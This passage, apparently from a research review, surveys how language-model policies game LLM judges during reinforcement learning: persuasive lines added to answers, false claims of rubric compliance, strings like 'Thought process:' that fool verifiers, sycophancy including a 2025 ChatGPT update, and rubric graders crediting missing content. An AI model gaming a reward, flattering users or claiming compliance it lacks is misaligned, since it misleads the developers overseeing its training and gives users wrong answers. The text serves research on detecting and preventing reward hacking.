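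*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on maths, where tone should not affect the score. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six benchmarks, and people checked the solutions. Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added line that used one of seven persuasion techniques. The table covers four of the judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 72 billion parameters) on all six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per technique.

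| Technique | What the added line does | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says the judge approved similar work before | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to repay the writer's effort | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Says a logical judge will naturally agree | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Says an expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
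| Flattery | Compliments the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Says most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report averages that leave out every case in which the persuasive line failed. With those cases included, plain compliments did almost nothing, and appeals to pity or popularity backfired. The largest gain in the table's data was 8%, when a line appealing to consistency raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19.

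The paper concludes that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but this overstates the attack's effect on GPT-4o. The average score GPT-4o gave rose in 14 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and fell in the other 28. Claims of majority support lowered it on every benchmark, by up to 6.5%. Only reciprocity and consistency raised it on most benchmarks (five and four out of six, respectively).

Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. The persuasive lines worked more often on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion version, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion only partly helped. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, this weakened appeals to consistency and pity but not to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason first tended to make it easier to persuade, because its justification included the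 persuasive line.

Combining techniques had a larger effect. On the same Qwen judge, consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, while consistency and identity together raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%. In pairwise comparisons, adding a consistency line to one of two solutions raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other solution's win rate hardly changed.

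A bigger problem is that this judge gave the wrong solutions an average of 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5 before any attempt to persuade it. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but if a judge often misses the error, a policy can score well with convincing mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes this outcome in self-play, where a model trains on its own judgments without a reference answer. Its errors became more convincing, but its answers did not become more correct.

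Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading helped much more there than a warning did for Hwang and colleagues. The judge then rejected almost all of the errors it had been accepting. This seems to conflict with the master key results, where judges that solved the problem themselves may have been more easily fooled. The difference is probably that those judges had a reference answer to compare with their own solution, while this one had only the response. The method can work only on problems the judge can solve.

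### Praise for the response itself

Hand-written self-praise has had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues' self-praising responses almost always lost, while claims of authority often fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier. More worryingly, policies have learned self-praise during training when nobody was looking for an attack.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports an early case in which the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The policy earned a reward only if a verifier decided that its response met every criterion in a rubric. The developers added two criteria to every rubric, one of which required the response to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations. They report that this fully solved the problem.

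*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such claims can raise a score. It trained policies with GRPO on science questions, using Qwen3-32B to check each response against a rubric. One policy had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubrics and was told to maximize its score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this policy's responses for references to the rubric or assurances that the response was correct or well structured.

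One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution under a constraint. The policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks but gave 0.648 to another policy's response that contained actual formulas.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the 3,082 flagged responses, requiring it to quote supporting text and give no credit for bare claims of correctness. The average score over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422, so the flagged responses lost an average of about 0.54 each. A further check of the quotations lowered the overall average only to 0.404.

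A stricter prompt might also lower the scores of honest answers. The comparison policy's average barely changed (0.894 to 0.889), but that doesn't rule this out, because the search had flagged only 1.7% of its responses and the judge therefore regraded very few. Still, strictness alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop for responses like the Boltzmann one.

The exploit also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight sampled responses received full rubric credit, so the rubric gave GRPO no differences to learn from and could no longer push the policy back toward real answers.

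Wang and colleagues suspect the policy picked up the habit by imitating the larger model's answers, which may have contained claims of compliance alongside real content. Reinforcement learning may then have kept the claims because they were enough to earn the reward. The comparison policy, which rarely developed the habit, had instead learned from the probabilities the larger model assigned to each token in the policy's own drafts. To study such exploits under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues built an artificial training environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

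### Agreement with the user

The classic study of sycophancy is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested, and found that human preference data tended to favour responses that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

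The best-known case in a released product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

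OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was a poor test for a model that pleased people too much.

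Reward models released after that episode still show the bias. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the suggestion.

| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion | Favours a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
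| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally the first figure would be 0% and the second 100%, since every model could already identify the right answer. DeBERTa's 63.3% probably overstates its sycophancy, because it also abandoned the right answer 40% of the time when the user had suggested it, so much of its behaviour looks like noise. The AllenAI result is clearer evidence, because that model almost always kept the right answer when the user agreed and abandoned it more than half the time when the user didn't. A linear correction like the one for length could not reduce the harmful agreement without side effects such as reducing helpful agreement.

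In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how agreeable the responses were in three preference datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, people chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and in the rest the two were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference a weak signal. But excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, about as often as they chose the longer one in the same data (58%). The figure for agreeable responses was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

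Much of this agreement was deserved, because users are often right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

Training does not always amplify a bias toward sycophancy in the preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families at each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of test and model family, by 4.2 points on average. Before that stage, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. One of the largest increases came later, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

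These models learned preferences through DPO or a related method, so the results don't directly test training against a separate reward model. They are still a real problem for the view that preferences are the main cause, since DPO did greatly amplify the bias toward longer answers. Part of the dispute may be about measurement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers mixes up how far a user's claim moves a model with how strongly the model favored its original answer.

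A developer can also write sycophancy into a judge's instructions by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers selected 20 values likely to cause trouble and, for each value, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy under two rubrics, one that emphasized the value and one that favoured its opposite.

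After 1,000 steps, the policies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases under the emphasizing rubrics and 36.9% under the opposing ones. The gap grew steadily, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, so the experiment shows that a badly specified value can cause sycophancy, but not that most values do.

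Training against a small judge has produced more extreme sycophancy. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A judge of the same size scored how well each prediction captured the meaning and information of the real line. The policy learned to write long, excessively polite replies with repeated affirmations. Its reward reached about 1.8 out of 2 when it reasoned before replying and 1.4 when it didn't.

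Two annotators then compared its lines with the real ones in 100 conversations. Neither version of the trained policy won any comparisons, although the original model had won 36.5%. Gandhi and colleagues also found repetition, needless questions and replies that listed several options in parentheses, so politeness was only part of the failure. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the policy had not trained against Claude and might have found different tricks if it had.

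### Are the gains too small to matter?

Hwang and colleagues' hand-written persuasive lines raised scores by a few percent. Raina and colleagues raised dialogue scores much more, from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5, with four-word phrases, but they found those phrases by searching against the judge, so the comparison is unfair. Zheng and colleagues' hand-written response also did badly against Llama 3 until an automated search improved it. Hwang and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much an optimized appeal would raise scores.

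Self-praise and sycophancy can be as effective as better-known exploits. In the *OPD Before RL* experiment, the policy lost about half of its score once the judge stopped crediting bare claims. In a separate run, the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers, and regrading lowered its average by less, from 0.677 to 0.362. Padding a correct answer raised the AllenAI reward model's preference for a wrong one from 19% to 44%, while a user's wrong suggestion raised it from zero to 58%. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, and only the second excluded questions the model initially got wrong.

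Even a small gain could matter under a weak KL penalty. The consistency line raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's average on one benchmark from 3.57 to 3.63, a gain of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every response gained that much, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of including the line by exp(0.012/β). That factor is only 1.13 at β = 0.1, but about 160,000 at β = 0.001, the value in *OPD Before RL*. A line that started in one response in 10,000 would then appear in 94% of them.

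A real training run would probably stop long before that optimum. If a policy samples 4,096 responses per step, a line that appears in one of every 10,000 responses comes up about once every two or three steps, and a gain of 0.012 would be much smaller than the ordinary variation between responses. That may be why none of these papers reports a policy that learned to compliment its judge. By contrast, claims of compliance, which the policy may already have learned by imitation, spread to three-quarters of its responses.

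## How do policies fool a judge that grades against a checklist?

A judge that gives one overall rating may reward length, confidence or self-praise. Developers turned to rubrics partly to prevent this, because a rubric replaces one broad question about quality with many narrow yes-or-no questions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted each item to be objective and to cover a single aspect of quality, so that it would be easy to check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds that rubrics let developers see why a response scored well and control what training rewards.

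Early results with rubrics were encouraging. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of various sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately altered. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when it had a rubric, and small judges improved most. Policies trained on rubric scores also did better on HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final grades, so some of that gain could have come from fooling the judge. Separate policies trained on science rubrics beat those trained on plain single ratings by up to a relative 7% on multiple-choice science questions, and that gain is harder to attribute to fooling the judge.

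### How a rubric becomes a score

A response's score is the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns by meeting desirable criteria and avoiding listed faults.

One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' data covers how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. Suppose answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 at once, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

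| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | no | yes |
| Shows that the formula gives 780, then notes the lower safe dose | 3 | first half only | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | no |
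| Says the results indicate severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | 2 | first half only | no |
| Fault: does not mention the risk of overcorrection | 1 | has the fault | avoids the fault |

A strict judge gives A 8 of 23 points (0.35) and B 10 (0.43). A judge that counts the two half-met criteria as met gives A 13 points (0.57), more than B. In a GRPO group of these two answers, A would get an advantage of +1 and B −1. Training would then push the policy toward recommending a dose five times too high, even though the judge correctly gave A no credit for its dosing advice.

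### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, measured how much of this undeserved credit a policy gains during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

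A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference reward. Judged against the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria on the starting policy's responses. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure was about 5% in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts and identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. They then computed

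exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Domain | Weak judge, first to last test | Strong judge, range over training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the strong judge, the exploitation rate showed no upward trend. With the weak judge, the policy improved at first, and its medical score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps. That score then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same 25 points.

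The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a policy's responses vary from sample to sample. Even if the policy never changed, some criteria would be newly credited, and some of those wrongly. The strong judge's rate may also overstate its errors, since some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts. On a measure of agreement (macro-F1), gpt-oss-120b scored about 80 out of 100, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

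Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion protects against one model's mistakes, but not against mistakes all three share. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and newer versions of the other two models on 2,458 verdicts with human labels. The models' errors overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. On that reading, the models shared more errors than chance predicts, but most errors were not shared.

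*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that errors overlapped much more between cheaper language model judges and two models that output only a choice and a confidence level. On these two models' most confident errors, the language model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% and 87% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. However, most of the test sets used graded scales, and the judges may all interpret the grades more strictly than the human raters did. Peng and colleagues' yes-or-no criteria are closer to the ones the panel judged.

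A frontier panel is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, had the policy write an answer y to each question x, and computed

gap = average per token of [log P(y given x) − log P(y given x and C)]

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy, without seeing the rubric, becomes more likely to write the answers it would write if it saw the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. A developer could have used the gap to stop the weak-judge runs near their best point, but could not have found that point from GPT-4o-mini's scores because they kept rising.

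The same test showed that the policy could already write much better answers. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when its prompt included the rubric, while the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini never scored above about 0.38 without it.

### Three ways to give undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted these into three groups:

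- **Crediting part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The judge accepts a response that meets only some of the requirements, as in answer A's two half-met criteria. In another version, the criterion requires three symptoms and the judge accepts two.
- **Treating unstated content as stated (34.6%).** Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give a clear example. Someone who has had a stent fitted wants to know how often to go for checkups and whether this depends on the region. To meet one criterion, the response must ask where the patient lives. It says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.
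- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The response covers the right topic, or a related idea, without making the required claim. One criterion requires the response to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and so dilutes the blood. A judge making this error might accept a general remark that blood volume changes during pregnancy.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges. They also barely changed between medicine and science, or as training went on.

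To derive these categories, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the training judge had failed in each case, based on the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's three explanations. They clustered these sentences into categories, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned each case to one.

This procedure limits what the categories can show. GPT-5.4 was on the panel, and its instructions assumed that the training judge was wrong. It worked from the judges' explanations rather than the response, and those explanations may not give the real reasons for the verdicts. The instructions also told it to name the requirement that the judge had failed to enforce and to leave out all subject matter. The categories therefore describe how a response fell short of a criterion, not what made the judge accept it. If a judge accepted a false claim of compliance, like those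 Wang and colleagues found in *OPD Before RL*, the error could fall into any of the three groups.

The groups are also not clearly separated. In one of the paper's sample descriptions for unstated content and one for loose matching, the judge accepted "broad plausibility" instead of the exact characterization required. The stable proportions may also partly reflect the rubrics, since a dataset with many compound criteria gives a judge many chances to accept an answer that meets only part of a criterion.

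Other work independently supports two of the categories. Peng and colleagues inspected frontier judges' errors by hand and found two main types. One was partial satisfaction, and the other was the opposite mistake, in which the judge imposes requirements that the rubric doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues could not have found this second mistake in the training judges, because their data includes only cases where those judges gave credit. If the panel members made it, however, some of the training judge's correct decisions would be counted as errors.

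Fan and Yoon tested directly whether judges give credit when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 responses from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Deleting the required content therefore lowered these rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting general statements did.

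Some of those awards may have been wrong from the start, with no required content to delete. Such cases would make the judges look worse on the deletion test, but the judges would still have credited missing content. In training runs with each of the two judges, the proxy reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

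A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A response names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks.

To see how much such gaps matter, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models compare the original policy's answers with those of the policy trained on medical questions with the strong judge as grader. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

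The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The prompt for these ratings included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for judging medical answers, but they describe almost exactly how the two policies differed, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

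The reversal was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. Excluding ties, majority votes favoured the trained policy on 68% of prompts with the rubrics, but favoured the original policy on 57% without them. The trained policy's HealthBench score still rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so a benchmark that scores answers with rubrics can miss the damage that training on rubrics causes.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, held 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. If every rubric had this balance, an answer that included everything the rubric rewards but failed every check for errors would score at least 0.90, while an error-free answer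 that included none of those things would score about 0.09.

Training changed the policy in the direction these weights reward. The policy met 42.5% of presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%, while the share of error and constraint criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was on criteria that required safety disclaimers, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

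Longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise as the policy met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false did not (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to have come from making more claims. These correlations come from single training runs. Researchers could test the explanation by training again with more weight on the checks for errors.

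Adding more negative criteria might not be enough, because they are hard to write well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the negative criteria from machine-written rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

A general requirement can cover some mistakes that nobody predicted. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on a fixed template.

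## Which of a judge's weaknesses does training find first?

Most of the tests described so far measure how often a verifier accepts a given bad response. But training can reward a response only after the policy has produced it, so exposure is the false-positive rate multiplied by the policy's propensity to produce the response.

For a training step with N responses,

exposure = N · propensity · false-positive rate

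which is the average number of rewards per step that a pattern earns at the start of training.

Suppose N is 256. The policy claims in 2% of its responses that some authority has confirmed its answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these claims, which earns 256 · 0.02 · 0.61 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. In another 1%, the policy declares its answer correct with a vague justification, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, for about 2.3 rewards per step. The claims of authority therefore earn more at first, although a developer who tested only the judge would worry more about the vague justifications.

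Lyu and colleagues ran almost exactly this contest. They fine-tuned a policy on data that contained the two patterns at 2% and 1%, then trained it against a judge with those false-positive rates. The policy produced the vague justifications less often than intended, so the measured exposures in one run were 3.3 and 1.35. It exploited the claims of authority first, at step 60 in that run and at step 50 in a second run.

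### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

Those two runs followed a larger experiment on 14 patterns. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues' worthless responses, and the other was the master key "Thought process:". The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, produced these patterns unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 responses.

Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies and rotated these shares, so a pattern that was common in one policy was rare in another. This meant that how often the policy produced a pattern did not depend on how often a judge accepted it.

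To measure false-positive rates, they chose one string for each pattern and tried it on 471 maths problems. The table shows the results for two of the strings. It includes an eighth judge, Qwen3.8, which they audited but did not train against.

| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | 63% | 61% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 13% | 37% |
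| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify 0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B (2026) | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (2026) | 0% | 1.5% |

Of the two newest judges, Qwen3.6 accepts "{" on most problems but rarely accepts the other 13 strings, so its average acceptance rate over all 14 is only about 6%. Qwen3.8 rarely accepts any of them. Lyu and colleagues left it out of training because its highest exposure would have been below 0.17.

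An average over similar strings can also hide one that fools the judge far more often. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B accepted 8.3% of responses made only of symbols, but accepted "{" alone at a far higher rate.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with no KL penalty and the judge as the only source of reward. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues tracked the share of test outputs that showed it, were wrong and still passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. They later added six runs with only two seeded patterns each, and four in which a rule rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, correctly predicted the pattern that the policy exploited first.

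| Runs | Exposure | False-positive rate alone | Propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation (12) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two seeded patterns (6) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern masked by a rule (4) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern had the highest product of false-positive rate and propensity, though it ranked highest on neither measure alone.

The 12 main runs share three starting policies, so they are not independent tests. Each of the six two-pattern runs had its own starting policy. Exposure gave the correct prediction for all nine starting policies, compared with two for the false-positive rate and four for propensity. However, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy in the two-pattern runs only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest, and near-ties are presumably harder to predict.

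The one failure among the masked runs shows another limit. The pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so the fake message offered little advantage. The policy instead exploited claims of authority, which ranked third in exposure.

In two masked runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the pattern it had exploited without the rule. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited something else instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

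Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure. Policies first exploited a pattern after it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling the rate at which a pattern earns rewards roughly halves the time until exploitation begins. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began within the predicted window but earlier than the central estimate.

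These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned verifier but not the model it came from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both judges on hard problems. All three exploited the fine-tuned verifier, but only one exploited the original model. That run was the only one in which a pattern's exposure to the original model exceeded 1.92, the lowest value at which exploitation occurred in the main runs. A stronger policy might still exploit the original model if it produced the right strings more often.

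### Why did only hard problems lead to exploitation?

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts before training, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems. The 12 runs on easy problems had none, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4.

The explanation lies in how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, giving each of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation, in the version that divides by 7 instead of 8, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response then has the advantage

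A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response's advantage is about 2.5. An accepted response's advantage falls to about 0.9 if the judge accepts half the group, and to zero if it accepts all eight. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary maths training, where the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as the policy improves.

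On hard problems, most honest attempts fail, so an exploit that passes is often the only response to do so. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

The size of the advantage is only part of the explanation, because the judge also rejects some instances of the pattern, and training discourages those. A pattern's average advantage is roughly

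(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

so the pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. Take a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. With q at 0.21, as on the hard problems, the average advantage is about +1. With q at 0.64, as on the easy ones, it is about −0.06, so training slightly discourages the pattern.

Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity to get a second score. Like exposure, the second score predicted the first exploit in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs. It separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better, mainly because it gave lower scores to patterns that earned many rewards on easy problems but little advantage.

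Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between the advantage an accepted response gets on hard problems and the advantage it gets on easy ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, an accepted response would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and less than 0.4 on easy ones, so dropping it would probably not be enough to remove the effect.

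The hard and easy sets also mixed two problem collections in different proportions. The gap in acceptance rates was about the same within one collection, but nobody has repeated the training on that collection alone.

### A later exploit can replace the first

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the one that dominates at the end of training. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern took over after the first did, 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and had replaced it by step 300. In all three, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

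Suppose a policy starts with an acceptance rate q of 0.21 and begins to exploit a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. As the pattern fills more of each group, q rises toward 0.61 and, by the same formula, the pattern's average advantage falls toward zero. When q is near 0.61, a pattern with a 90% acceptance rate still has an average advantage of about 0.6, so training now reinforces it more than the first pattern, provided the policy still produces it sometimes. In one run the policy had stopped producing the better-accepted pattern, and the first exploit remained.

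Later exploits appeared in six runs, and each had a higher false-positive rate than the exploit before it. A judge's most permissive weakness may therefore matter more in a long training run than its rank by exposure suggests.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Lyu and colleagues kept the judges the same and changed how often the policy produced each pattern. Wang and colleagues instead changed the judge, using CHERRL, an artificial environment they built for rubric-based training. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and another adds a 0.5 bonus if the response contains a particular feature. The bonus is deliberately undeserved, so the rubric score alone can serve as the reference reward.

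Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, medical questions and instruction following, with four features per task. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had passed set thresholds.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Task | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Medical | step 68 | 1.02 |
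| Particular words | Medical | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | step 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | step 301 | 0.86 |
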